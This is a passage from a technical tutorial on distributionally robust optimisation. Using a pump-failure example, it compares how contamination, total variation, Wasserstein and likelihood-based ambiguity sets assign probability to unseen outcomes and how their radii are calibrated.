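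If the outcome with the lowest loss has probability of at least ε, the total variation worst case moves ε from that outcome to the one with the highest loss and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Here it moves 0.1 from A to D, which raises the expected loss from the nominal 0.45 to 0.45 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45. In a restricted total variation ball, which excludes unseen outcomes, the 0.1 goes to C instead and the worst-case loss is only 0.85.

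### How one unseen outcome dominates

If D's loss is 1,000 instead of 10, the worst-case loss rises to 100.405 under contamination and to 100.45 under total variation, but stays at 0.50 in the reverse set. As with the likelihood ball, the total variation result depends almost entirely on D, the one outcome with no data. All 20 observations together account for 0.45 of the 100.45. Doubling every recorded loss would add another 0.45, while raising the guess for D from 1,000 to 1,010 would add 1.

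Whether this distorts the decision depends on what the engineer can do about D. If every available option leaves D's loss at 1,000, the term ε × 1,000 is the same for all of them and does not affect their ranking. Contamination then ranks the options by mean loss, as ordinary training does, and total variation ranks them by CVaR.

If the engineer can pay to reduce D's loss to zero, the guess greatly affects how much to pay. With D's loss at 10, this protection lowers the worst-case loss by 0.60 under either set, because C becomes the outcome with the largest loss. At a price of 0.60, the protection recovers its price on average only if leaks make up at least 6% of next year's entries. With D's loss at 1,000, the engineer would pay up to 99.6.

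### When losses have no upper limit

Many losses have no maximum. For example, a shop that runs out of stock loses more the higher demand is, and a forecast can miss by any amount. The worst-case loss is then infinite for any ε above zero, as it is in the likelihood ball, because R can be concentrated on outcomes with arbitrarily large losses. This is true for every decision, so the worst-case loss can't be used to choose between them. Total variation has the same problem, because its ball contains the contamination set.

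Choosing the set more carefully does not remove the problem. In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) look for the smallest set that contains the true distribution with a given reliability when an adversary may have moved a share α of the probability before sampling. This set is a likelihood ball widened by total variation α, and its worst-case loss is also infinite. (With both radii at 0.1, D's upper probability in the running example would be 0.195.) They attribute the infinite loss to the lack of assumptions about the true distribution. A learner who knows that the distribution is normal, for example, can often rule out members that have a lump of probability at one distant point, but a new kind of failure may produce such a lump.

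Another option is to restrict the contaminating share to reweighting the data, by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst case is then (1 − ε) times the mean plus ε times CVaR at α. With α = 0.9, that gives 0.655 in the running example. The worst case is finite for any finite sample, but D again has probability zero.

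A planner can also bound the outcomes by hand. Chen and colleagues examine two ways to do this that Jiang and Guan proposed in 2018. One replaces the largest possible loss with the largest loss among sampled scenarios. Suppose that each unsold item costs a shop 3 and each missing item costs it 8. Whatever quantity the shop orders, its largest sampled loss is at least about 2.2 times the gap between the highest and lowest sampled demand. That gap keeps growing as the planner draws more scenarios, so the result depends on how many the planner draws.

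The other uses a box that extends three standard deviations on each side of the mean. Chen and colleagues give an example in which this box contains none of the possible outcomes. Each outcome sets one of ten coordinates to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0, and all 20 outcomes are equally likely. Each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.316, so the box ends at ±0.949, short of the 1 or −1 in every outcome.

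### Confining the contamination to a learned region

Chen and colleagues keep the contamination but restrict where it can go. They learn a bounded region that holds most of the data, which they call the *bulk set*, and require R to lie inside it. The calibration has four steps:

1. Split the sample at random into a fitting part and a selection part.
2. Use the fitting part to define a score that grows with distance from the centre of the data. One choice is distance in units of the fitted covariance, which gives ellipsoidal regions. Another is the largest deviation in any single coordinate, which gives boxes.
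3. Score the m points in the selection part and compute a safety margin r = √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed proportion below every possible threshold is within r of the true proportion.
4. Choose the smallest threshold that has at least a share 1 − γ + r of the selection scores at or below it. The region is everything with a score up to that threshold.

With confidence 1 − δ, the region then contains at least 1 − γ of the training distribution, with no assumption about the distribution's tails. With 1,000 selection points and γ = δ = 0.05, the margin r is 0.043, so the threshold is the 993rd smallest score and seven points fall outside the region.

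The guarantee needs a lot of data. At δ = 0.05, certifying γ = 0.05 takes 738 selection points, and certifying γ = 0.01 takes more than 18,000. For the 20 observations in the running example, r would be 0.30 even if all were used for selection, so no region could be certified at that confidence to hold more than about 70% of the distribution.

The learner then minimises

(1 − ε) × mean loss inside the region + ε × largest loss inside the region

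The mean can come from the data or from a fitted model. For piecewise linear losses, such as inventory costs and absolute errors, the largest loss over an ellipsoid or a box has an exact formula, so standard solvers can handle the whole problem.

Whatever lies outside the region needs a separate bound. For non-negative losses with a finite mean square at deployment, Chen and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the expected deployment loss is at most

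(1 − ε′) × mean inside + ε′ × largest loss inside + M × √(mass outside)

M is the root-mean-square loss at deployment, and ε′ combines the contamination that lands inside the region with any mismatch between the learner's model and the true training distribution. The mass outside the region is at most (1 − ε)γ plus the contamination that lands there. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 0.21 × M if all the contamination lands inside the region and 0.38 × M if it all lands outside. A version of the bound with other powers requires only that the loss have a finite moment of some order above one.

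### Tests on stock orders, house prices and online comments

In the first of Chen and colleagues' three experiments, a shop orders five products before it knows demand, with the costs of 3 and 8 above. The 2,000 training points came from a heavy-tailed distribution. In the test data, 0%, 10% or 20% of the points were spikes in which demand for all five products rose at once by six times the distribution's scale, a measure of its spread. Over 100 repetitions with spikes, the region method had a better trade-off between the mean and variance of cost than three KL methods and one that limits how far probability can move. Without spikes, it was too cautious at large ε, but its best setting roughly matched the others.

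The KL methods reached the limit of what reweighting can do. One of them drew 50 scenarios at a time, and its decisions stopped changing once the radius passed log 50, or about 3.9. At that radius, a KL ball over 50 equally likely scenarios can put all its weight on the most costly one.

The spikes were a favourable test because they almost certainly fell inside the region. Based on the stated settings, a typical spike is about 8.5 scale units from the centre after allowing for the correlation between products, while the region's edge is at roughly 13. The experiment therefore supports the method for surges within the range of the training data, but it does not test the tail bound.

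In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted Californian house prices. They trained a linear model on the eastern half of the data and tested it on the westernmost 20%, leaving out the 30% in between. They chose each method's settings by cross-validation on the eastern data. They also reported a diagnostic run that used the settings with the lowest worst-2% error on the western test data. The table gives errors in dollars.

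| Method | Average error | Average of worst 2% | Average error, tuned on west | Average of worst 2%, tuned on west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination in a region | 106,900 | 238,900 | 93,100 | 212,300 |
| Wasserstein (limits movement) | 123,200 | 265,000 | 98,100 | 225,500 |
| KL | 126,600 | 276,400 | 111,100 | 224,100 |
| CVaR | 129,900 | 272,500 | 118,900 | 264,700 |
| Ridge (penalises large coefficients) | 132,000 | 276,600 | 99,900 | 239,900 |
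| Ordinary training (absolute error) | 126,600 | 276,600 | 126,600 | 276,600 |

The region method's average error was 13% lower than its closest rival's when settings were chosen using eastern data, and 5% lower when they were chosen using western data. Much of the advantage therefore came from how well eastern data could tune each method. The contamination set may not explain all of the remaining 5%, because the region method also took its mean from a fitted model of prices and features, while the others used the raw data.

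The shape of the region also mattered. Chen and colleagues used an ellipsoid for the features and a separate interval for the price, so R can include ordinary features with unusual prices. A single ellipsoid around both would keep features and prices related as they were in the east. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a joint ellipsoid and under a symmetry assumption, ε has no effect on the chosen predictor, because the mean error and the largest error are proportional to the same quantity. In their runs with a joint ellipsoid, the results hardly changed with ε.

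The third experiment used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. It measured robustness by accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, each defined by an identity mentioned in the comment and the comment's label. Chen and colleagues added contamination to GroupDRO, a method that optimizes for the worst mixture of known groups, and trained a linear classifier on word counts.

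| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.891 | 0.022 |
| Contamination alone | 0.899 | 0.185 |
| CVaR | 0.835 | 0.230 |
| χ² | 0.798 | 0.247 |
| GroupDRO | 0.770 | 0.456 |
| GroupDRO with contamination | 0.828 | 0.516 |

Most of the improvement in the worst group came from knowing the groups. Contamination added another six percentage points and also raised mean accuracy, although 0.516 is barely better than chance on a binary label. With a small neural network instead of the linear classifier, contamination again raised worst-group accuracy, from 0.425 to 0.485, but mean accuracy fell from 0.856 to 0.829.

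We can learn little about unseen comments from these results. To make training practical, Chen and colleagues replaced the largest loss in the region with a smoothed maximum over the comments in each training batch. That term can give more weight to a difficult comment in the batch but none to a comment that nobody has collected, so contamination was another form of reweighting in this experiment.

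### What happens outside the region

An unseen outcome affects the learner's objective only if it lies inside the region. Suppose the plant had a much longer log with the same frequencies, and the engineer learned a region that contained A, B and C but not D. The largest loss inside the region would be 4, and the objective would be 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.805, whether the loss from a leak was 10 or 1,000. Protection against leaks would not lower the objective, just as it did not under the KL ball.

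Enlarging the region helps only up to a point. In the stock experiment, Chen and colleagues found unstable results at the smallest γ they could certify, where the single most extreme selection point set the boundary. They suggest leaving about ten selection points outside the region when there are around 1,000. With γ at 0.10 or more, the region was too small and the method lost much of its advantage.

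The tail term in the bound covers D, but it depends on M, which includes D's own loss. If a tenth of next year's entries are leaks with a loss of 1,000 each, M is about 316 and the tail term is about 120, enough to cover the 100 that leaks add to the expected loss. The engineer cannot get this value of M from the log, where the recorded failures have a root-mean-square loss of about 1.02. Using 1.02 instead would give a tail term of 0.39.

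## Distance-based sets: unseen points near and far from the data

The bulk set allows contamination anywhere inside a boundary and none outside it. A more gradual restriction penalizes distance from the data, so a nearby outcome can receive more probability than a remote one.

### The cost of moving probability

Turning the nominal distribution into another distribution Q means moving probability between outcomes. A *transport plan* lists how much moves from each outcome z to each outcome z′. Its cost is the amount of each move times the distance covered, added up over all moves. The *Wasserstein distance* is the cost of the cheapest plan:

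W(Q, P̂) = min over plans π of Σ π(z, z′) d(z, z′)

The amounts leaving each z must add up to P̂(z), and the amounts arriving at each z′ must add up to Q(z′). Probability that stays at z counts as moving a distance of zero. The *Wasserstein ball* contains every Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ, so its radius ρ limits the average distance that probability moves.

The running example now needs distances. Suppose the engineer places A, B, C and D at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale of how far an outcome departs from normal running, and sets the budget at 0.1. To find D's upper probability, let T(z) be the probability that moves from z to D:

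maximise Σ T(z)  subject to  Σ d(z, D) T(z) ≤ ρ  and  0 ≤ T(z) ≤ P̂(z)

Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation*, prove that this linear program gives the upper probability. Moves to anywhere other than D would only use up the budget. Since every unit of probability that reaches D counts equally, the best plan takes the cheapest units first, starting with the observations nearest to D:

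1. C is one step away, so moving all of its 0.05 costs 0.05.
2. B is two steps away, so the remaining 0.05 of the budget moves 0.025.

D's upper probability is therefore 0.075. It is positive at every radius above zero and reaches 1 when the radius equals the average distance from the data to D, here 2.65.

An unseen outcome at distance 10 from all the data could have a probability of at most 0.1/10, or 0.01. The likelihood ball of radius 0.1 allows 0.095 whether the outcome is near or far. A Wasserstein ball can therefore give a meteorite a lower maximum probability than a coolant leak, as long as the engineer places the meteorite further from the data.

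### Sets with a fixed mean and covariance

The older sets that fix a few properties of the distribution also take account of location. If a set contains every distribution with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ as the nominal one, the upper probability of a point x is

1/(1 + d²),  where d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here d is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which for one variable is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. For several variables, it also accounts for their correlations. Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin found the formula in 1960.

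The running example has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.57. D is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, so its upper probability is 0.045 if outcomes can fall anywhere on the real line. The distribution that reaches this bound puts the other 0.955 on a single unobserved point at about 0.23 and gives A, B and C no probability.

The next table compares the upper probabilities of unseen points at four positions. In the third row, the cost of a move is its squared distance.

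| Set | 0.35 (the mean) | 3 (D) | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ball, radius 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Wasserstein ball, budget 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Squared distance, budget 0.1 | 0.734 | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Same mean and variance | 1 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

The set with a fixed mean and variance allows a share of the probability as close to 1 as we like to sit at the mean, since a tiny remainder far away on each side can supply the whole variance. In the tails, the set depends on the data only through those two numbers. Nguyen and colleagues compare two samples with mean 0 and variance 1. The first has half its observations at −1 and half at 1. The second has 10% at −2, 40% at −½, 40% at ½ and 10% at 2. An observation at 3 is more plausible after the second sample, which already reaches 2, but the mean-variance formula gives 0.10 for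 both. A Wasserstein ball with budget 0.2 gives 0.10 for the first and 0.14 for the second.

Far from the data, the upper probability in a Wasserstein ball is the budget divided by the distance to the nearest observation, so it falls much more slowly than an exponential. Nguyen and colleagues also compare the decline to an exponential curve, but that comparison holds only near the data.

### Worst-case distributions in the ball

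For the worst-case expected loss, each move matters in proportion to the loss it adds per unit of distance.

| Move | Added loss | Distance | Added loss per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to D | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| B to D | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| A to D | 10 | 3 | 3.33 |
| B to C | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The worst case again moves all of C's probability, and then 0.025 from B, to D. The probabilities become 0.70 for A, 0.225 for B, 0 for C and 0.075 for D, for an expected loss of 0.975. C's probability rose in the KL ball's worst case, but here it falls to zero because C is the closest outcome to D.

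Of the 20 observations, the single C moves to D, half of one B moves to D, and the rest stay where they are. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that this pattern is general. If a worst-case distribution exists for N observations, one exists in which each observation moves to a single place, except that one may split between two. A worst-case distribution therefore needs at most N + 1 points, while earlier proofs gave limits of N + 3 and then N + 2. Kuhn and colleagues show that N points are enough if the loss is concave and the space of outcomes is bounded.

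The budget ρ is enforced through a penalty λ per unit of distance. Each observation z moves to the point z′ that maximizes ℓ(z′) − λ d(z, z′), and the worst-case expected loss is λρ plus the average of these maxima, at the λ that minimizes the total. In the example, λ is 4.5. An observation at C moves to D because 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 exceeds the value of staying, 4. An observation at B can split because staying and moving to D both give exactly 1. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, use this structure to compute the worst case directly, by dividing one budget among the observations.

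Because each observation has its own best destination, several unseen outcomes with different losses can pop at once, whereas in a divergence ball only the one with the largest loss can. Suppose an unseen outcome E with a loss of 5 lies at position −1, one step from A. Moving probability from A to E adds 5 to the loss per unit of distance, more than moving it from B to D. The worst case then gives 0.05 to D and 0.05 to E, and the expected loss is 1.00.

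### Small amounts sent very far

If D's loss rises to 1,000 while its position stays at 3, the worst-case expected loss rises to about 75. Taking distance into account does little to limit the effect of a nearby outcome with an enormous loss. If D also moves out to position 300, its probability is only 0.0003 and the worst-case expected loss is 0.78. The worst-case expected loss depends on how the loss grows relative to distance.

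Under contamination, the shop with unlimited demand had an infinite worst-case loss. In a Wasserstein ball the loss stays finite, because each missing item costs 8 and so the loss rises by at most 8 per unit of demand. For any order quantity, the worst-case expected loss is the average loss on the sample plus 8ρ. This is useful for forecasting cost, but the added 8ρ is the same for every order, so the shop orders what ordinary training would recommend, whatever the radius. The ball affects the decision only if the steepest slope of the loss depends on the decision, or if demand has a limit.

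If the loss grows faster than the distance, the worst case is infinite again. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give an example with one observation at 0 and a loss equal to the square of the outcome. With a budget of 0.1, all the moves below cost the same:

| Share moved | Distance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
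| 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

A share too small to show up in any realistic sample can therefore dominate the objective. The usual remedy is to set the transport cost to the distance raised to a power p, called the *order* of the Wasserstein distance. Gao and Kleywegt show that p must be large enough for the transport cost to grow at least as fast as the loss. For the squared loss, p = 2 makes every row of the table equally harmful per unit of transport cost, and the worst case is finite. The higher order also reduces the upper probability of remote outcomes, which now falls as the inverse square of the distance. A planner who chooses p to get a finite answer is therefore also judging how plausible remote outcomes are.

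When the loss grows at the same rate as the transport cost, the worst-case value can be finite even though no distribution attains it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn again put one observation at 0, but with a loss that is zero up to 1 and then rises by 1 per unit. Moving a share 1/k of the probability to distance ρk gives an expected loss of ρ − 1/k for large k, which approaches ρ as k grows without reaching it. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives a general condition for convex losses: no worst-case distribution exists if the loss is less steep at every observation than it can become elsewhere. A planner who wants to inspect the worst case as a stress test then finds only a sequence of increasingly remote scenarios.

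### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change to a photograph, for instance, may be too small for a person to notice. Training against such examples replaces each input with the most damaging version within some small distance of it. This is also a worst case over moved data, but it limits how far each observation moves instead of the average distance moved.

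The two limits can give an unseen outcome different probabilities. If each observation in the running example could move at most one step, A would become B, B would become C and C would become D. The expected loss would be 2.2, and D would get probability 0.05. If the limit were less than one step, no observation could reach another outcome, so D would get probability zero. The Wasserstein ball with budget 0.1 gives D probability 0.075, because observations that don't move leave more of the budget for those that do.

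For a convex loss and one version of the distance, *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* finds that the worst-case loss is the larger of two values. One comes from moving every observation by the full radius in its most damaging direction. The other is the average loss plus a multiple of the loss's steepest slope, a value approached by moving a vanishingly small share of the data very far.

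Gao and Kleywegt prove more generally that robust optimisation over shifted copies of the data can approximate a Wasserstein problem to any accuracy, and that the match is exact when the loss is concave in the outcome. Training against small alterations therefore protects against unseen points very close to the data, which are the ones that can receive the most probability within a Wasserstein ball. It offers no protection against outcomes farther from the data than each observation is allowed to shift.

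### The distance function decides what counts as novel

A divergence compares the probabilities of each outcome separately, so it does not account for how similar two outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with photographs, using a histogram of how many pixels have each shade of grey. A camera loses some contrast, so the recorded histogram is a slightly squeezed version of the true one. A third image is so dark that it shows little detail.

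| Distance from the recorded image | True image | Dark image |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Wasserstein | 30.7 | 84.0 |

Any KL ball large enough to contain the true image also contains the dark one. A Wasserstein ball with a radius between 30.7 and 84.0 contains the true image but not the dark one, because restoring the contrast moves pixels only a short distance along the grey scale.

Pump failures, unlike shades of grey, have no natural order, and nothing in the log puts a coolant leak (D) at position 3. With D there, reducing its loss to zero lowers the worst-case expected loss from 0.975 to 0.75, so the engineer would pay up to 0.225 for that protection. At that price, the protection recovers its cost on average if leaks make up at least 2.25% of next year's entries. If the engineer had placed D at distance 10 from everything, the whole budget would go to moving probability from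 B to C in the worst case. The worst-case expected loss would be 0.75 with or without the protection, so the protection would be worth nothing. D gets no probability in the worst case once its position passes 4, although its upper probability there is still well above zero.

The engineer can also rule out some moves entirely. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn define the ball within a chosen set of possible outcomes, and no member can place probability outside that set. This suits facts that are certain, such as that demand cannot be negative. It also suits a plant that will keep only air-cooled pumps, since removing D from that set avoids useless protection. If liquid-cooled pumps arrive after all, the exclusion still gives leaks an upper probability of zero at any radius, as the KL ball did.

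Distances can also make safety requirements easier to meet. With a KL or likelihood ball of radius 0.1, the plant had no practical way to keep a failure's upper probability below 1%. With a Wasserstein ball of budget 0.1, it can do so by keeping every observation more than 10 units from the failure, instead of collecting millions of observations. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compute such worst-case probabilities efficiently when linear limits, such as maximum temperatures and pressures, define the safe region. Relying on a wide margin makes sense for overheating, which pumps usually approach gradually, but the margin is a poor measure of the risk of a failure that occurs without intermediate readings.

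### Setting prices feature by feature

Some features in a dataset are more likely to change than others. In *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025) therefore set how much a change in each feature adds to the distance from the data. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features. One of their motivating cases is predicting the risk of homelessness from surveys, where rewording a question can change people's answers even though their circumstances are the same.

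Their distance between two records adds up a charge for each feature that differs. For a categorical feature with k possible values and a judged probability r of staying the same, the charge for any change is

log( r(k − 1) / (1 − r) )

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the old value's probability to that of any particular new value. For a numerical feature, the user estimates the probability r that the value will shift by at most u in either direction, and the penalty per unit of change is −log(1 − r)/u. The radius is −log θ, where the user chooses θ between 0 and 1, and a smaller θ gives more robustness.

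Suppose a feature has four possible values. If it has a 90% chance of staying the same, changing it adds log 27, or 3.30, to the distance between the original and changed records. If it has a 50% chance, changing it adds log 3, or 1.10. At θ = 0.5 the radius is 0.69, so the worst case could change the first feature in at most 21% of records and the second in at most 63%. Changing a feature that is certain to stay the same adds an infinite distance. During training, large weights on numerical features that add little distance when changed raise the worst-case loss the most, so the model relies on those features less.

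Sun and colleagues compared this model with the leading earlier version, which treats all features as equally likely to shift. They report these largest improvements:

| Measure | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in calibration error | 36.19% | 41.70% |
| Increase in AUC | 18.02% | 48.37% |

Calibration error is the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. These figures are maxima, so they indicate what good prices can achieve more than what a typical user would gain. Sun and colleagues also found the model still performed well when the judged probabilities were imprecise.

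The method needs no data from deployment, but it makes strong assumptions about the shift. Features may change for people with a given label, while the proportions of the labels stay fixed. Sun and colleagues enforce this by treating points with different labels as infinitely far apart, so the model has no protection against a rise in homelessness itself. Categorical features can also take only listed values, so the worst case can include combinations of answers that nobody has given, but only ones made from answers the survey offered.

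### Learning the distance from data

Data can replace some of these judgements. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, train the transport cost together with the decision. They look for the cost that gives the lowest worst-case loss, among those whose ball contains the true distribution with a required probability. With a Mahalanobis cost, for example, training can assign a high cost to moves in directions that greatly increase the loss and a low cost to moves in directions that hardly affect it. They tested the method on portfolio choice and linear regression.

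To check a candidate cost, Ohnemus and colleagues resample the data with replacement and count how often the resample stays within the radius of the original. They assume that deployment data come from the distribution that produced the sample, so the method addresses sampling error but not support shift. A resample of the engineer's 20 observations can contain only A, B and C, so the check never involves a move to D. If the cost of moving to D could be set separately, training could make it prohibitively high. This would lower the worst-case loss and still pass the check, even though the data contain no evidence that D is remote. A Mahalanobis cost limits this problem, because raising the cost of moving from C to D also raises the cost of moving between outcomes the check covers.

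Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a forecasting model's past errors instead. The model predicts a whole distribution for an outcome, such as the number of customers who will lose power in a storm. On held-out data, they record where each actual outcome fell in the predicted distribution. If the model were right, 5% of outcomes would exceed its 95th percentile.

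Suppose the model puts its 85th percentile at 40,000 customers and its 95th at 70,000, but 15% of held-out storms exceed 70,000. The correction then moves the outcome at 40,000 to 70,000. Zhou and colleagues apply the same correction to every distribution in the ball. This shifts the centre and also changes how far probability can move within the ball, because distances are still measured on the uncorrected scale. Probability can move further where the correction stretches the forecast. In their simulations and their study of power outages, the method led to lower regret (the extra loss compared with the best decision under the true distribution) than Wasserstein methods with a fixed or retrained forecaster. The gains were largest when retraining could not remove the model's errors.

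Their guarantees require held-out data drawn independently from the distribution the decision will face, and a single numerical outcome between known limits. The correction can therefore raise the probability of severe storms when the model sets it too low. It gives no probability to an outcome beyond the upper limit, and it cannot account for a change that begins after the held-out data end.

Wen and Yang replace distance with a generative model. One version uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Their ambiguity set contains the distributions of all generators whose reconstruction loss, a measure of how well they recover training examples, stays below a limit. They prove that this limit bounds KL(P̂‖Q), up to terms that do not depend on the generator's parameters. Training alternates between adjusting the generator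 to produce data on which the decision performs worse and adjusting the decision to perform better on that data. In tests on forecasting and image classification, they report better results on shifted data than earlier robust methods based on generative models.

The bound on KL(P̂‖Q) does not by itself distinguish unseen points near the data from those far away, so any such distinction has to come from the generator, which produces new data by recombining patterns from its training data. Relying on the generator assumes that future unseen data will resemble variations on past data. This is reasonable for photographs taken in new lighting, but a generator trained on the log of air-cooled pumps is unlikely to produce a coolant leak, even though the divergence bound would allow one.

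## How large the set should be

The examples so far have mostly used a radius of 0.1 without justifying it. A radius is set above zero because observed frequencies differ from the probabilities that produced them, and because those probabilities may change before deployment. More data narrows the first difference but doesn't reduce later change, so a radius that suits one problem can be badly wrong for the other.

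### Covering sampling error

Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed the usual calibration for φ-divergences in 2013, and Love and Bayraksan used it for their generator problem. With N observations and k possible outcomes, the radius is

φ″(1)/(2N) × χ²(k − 1, 1 − α)

φ″(1) is the second derivative of φ at 1. It equals 1 for the KL and likelihood divergences and 2 for both versions of χ². The other factor is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. As N grows, the probability that the ball contains the distribution that generated the data approaches 1 − α.

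In the running example, k = 4 and N = 20, so a 95% likelihood ball has a radius of 7.81/40, or 0.195, and D's upper probability is 0.18. With 2,000 observations, the radius and the upper probability are both about 0.002.

The approximation is poor when some outcomes are too rare to appear in the sample. If D has a true probability of 0.05, 36% of samples of 20 contain no D, and no KL ball around such a sample contains the true distribution. So a KL ball with nominal 95% confidence contains the true distribution at most 64% of the time.

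*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes a related proposal by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. They set the radius by how often a statistician with N observations would fail to tell two models apart. This radius also shrinks as N grows, because more data makes models easier to distinguish.

Such a radius offers no lasting protection against change. Suppose the pump log grows to 2,000 entries without a leak, and the engineer uses a likelihood ball whose radius matches the 95% zero-count bound. The radius and D's upper probability are then both about ln(20)/2,000, or 0.0015. If the plant then buys liquid-cooled pumps and leaks make up 5% of entries, the true rate is more than 30 times that upper probability. A ball that includes a 5% rate needs a radius of at least 0.051, which the engineer could not have worked out from the log.

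With only 20 entries, the same rule gives a radius of 0.15, which allows for a 5% leak rate. The engineer would have had this protection only because the log had so few entries on the old pumps, and would have lost it by collecting more. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most DRO guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes DRO a remedy for overfitting rather than for shifts that remain however large the sample gets.

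### Why the shape affects how fast the allowance shrinks

Two balls that both cover sampling error can treat an unseen outcome very differently. Let δ be the tolerated chance of failure, and give the likelihood ball the radius ε = ln(1/δ)/N. D's upper probability is then

1 − exp(−ε) = 1 − δ^(1/N)

which is exactly the zero-count bound.

Now consider an L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Pinsker's inequality relates the two distances:

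KL(P̂‖Q) ≥ ½ ‖P̂ − Q‖₁²

The L1 ball of radius √(2ε) around P̂ therefore contains the likelihood ball. Over this larger ball, D's upper probability is half the radius, √(2ε)/2, because the L1 distance is twice the total variation distance. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Observations | Likelihood ball | L1 ball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.087 | 5.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.0015 | 0.027 | 18 |
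| 200,000 | 0.000015 | 0.0027 | 183 |

The likelihood figure shrinks like 3/N and the L1 figure like 1.22/√N, so the ratio grows with the square root of the sample size.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for events with probability near one half and very loose for events with probability near zero. If a common fault made up half of 2,000 log entries, the likelihood ball would let its probability range from 0.473 to 0.527, a margin of 0.027 on each side. The L1 ball also gives D a margin of 0.027, even though the absence of D from all 2,000 entries restricts its probability to a much narrower range than the common fault's.

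After 2,000 observations, with D's loss at 10, D can add about 0.27 to the expected loss under the L1 ball and 0.015 under the likelihood ball. The L1 ball's extra caution is wasted if the plant keeps its air-cooled pumps. It is also a poor allowance for new pumps, because it depends on the length of the log and is still too small for a 5% leak rate.

Wasserstein balls can shrink even more slowly. Li and colleagues recount that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived a radius proportional to N^(−1/d) when each observation consists of d > 2 numbers. When d = 10, a hundred times as much data reduces the radius by only 37%. The upper probability of an outcome far from all the data is roughly proportional to the radius, so it falls just as slowly. For structured problems such as linear models, later work justified a radius proportional to 1/√N.

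### Bounding the loss without containing the truth

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn raise a more basic objection to divergence balls. If demand is continuous, the true distribution gives each exact value a probability of zero. A likelihood ball cannot give observed values zero probability, and a KL ball cannot give unobserved values positive probability, so both exclude a continuous true distribution, whatever the radius. A Wasserstein ball can contain it because each observation's probability can be spread over a continuous range of nearby values.

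Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replies that a ball can give valid bounds on the expected loss without containing the true distribution, as long as it contains some distribution with the same expected loss. If the sample includes losses above and below the true expected loss, some reweighting of the sample has that average loss. *Empirical likelihood* theory gives the radius at which the ball contains such a reweighting with the required probability.

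Only one number, the expected loss, has to be right, so the chi-squared quantile needs one degree of freedom instead of k − 1, where k is the number of possible outcomes. With k = 20 and 30 observations, this reduces the radius of a 95% likelihood ball from 0.50 to 0.064.

Lam tested both radii on the problem of a shop that orders 30 units of a product. Demand followed an exponential distribution with mean 20, rounded to k possible values between 0 and 50. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Lam drew 30 observations and checked whether the true expected loss lay between the best-case and worst-case figures. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, the true loss was in this range 99.6% of the time for k = 5 and 100% for larger k, so the ball was much larger than a 95% guarantee required. With one degree of freedom, the rate was between 94.1% and 95.4%.

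Lam then used continuous demand, for which the ball cannot contain the true distribution. The interval contained the true expected loss 91.9% of the time with 20 observations and 94.5% with 50.

This reply is weaker when an unseen outcome accounts for most of the expected loss. Lam's ball for continuous demand contains only reweightings of the sample. Suppose outcome D has a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 10,000, and no other loss exceeds 4. D contributes 10 to the expected loss, but 82% of samples of 200 do not contain it. In those samples no reweighting can give an average above 4, so the bound fails at any radius. Lam's guarantee still holds in the limit, but the sample would have to be large enough to contain D several times. A likelihood ball that can give D positive probability when it is missing from the sample allows it up to 0.015 at the zero-count radius for 200 observations.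 The worst-case expected loss is then at least 149, which is a valid but very loose bound.

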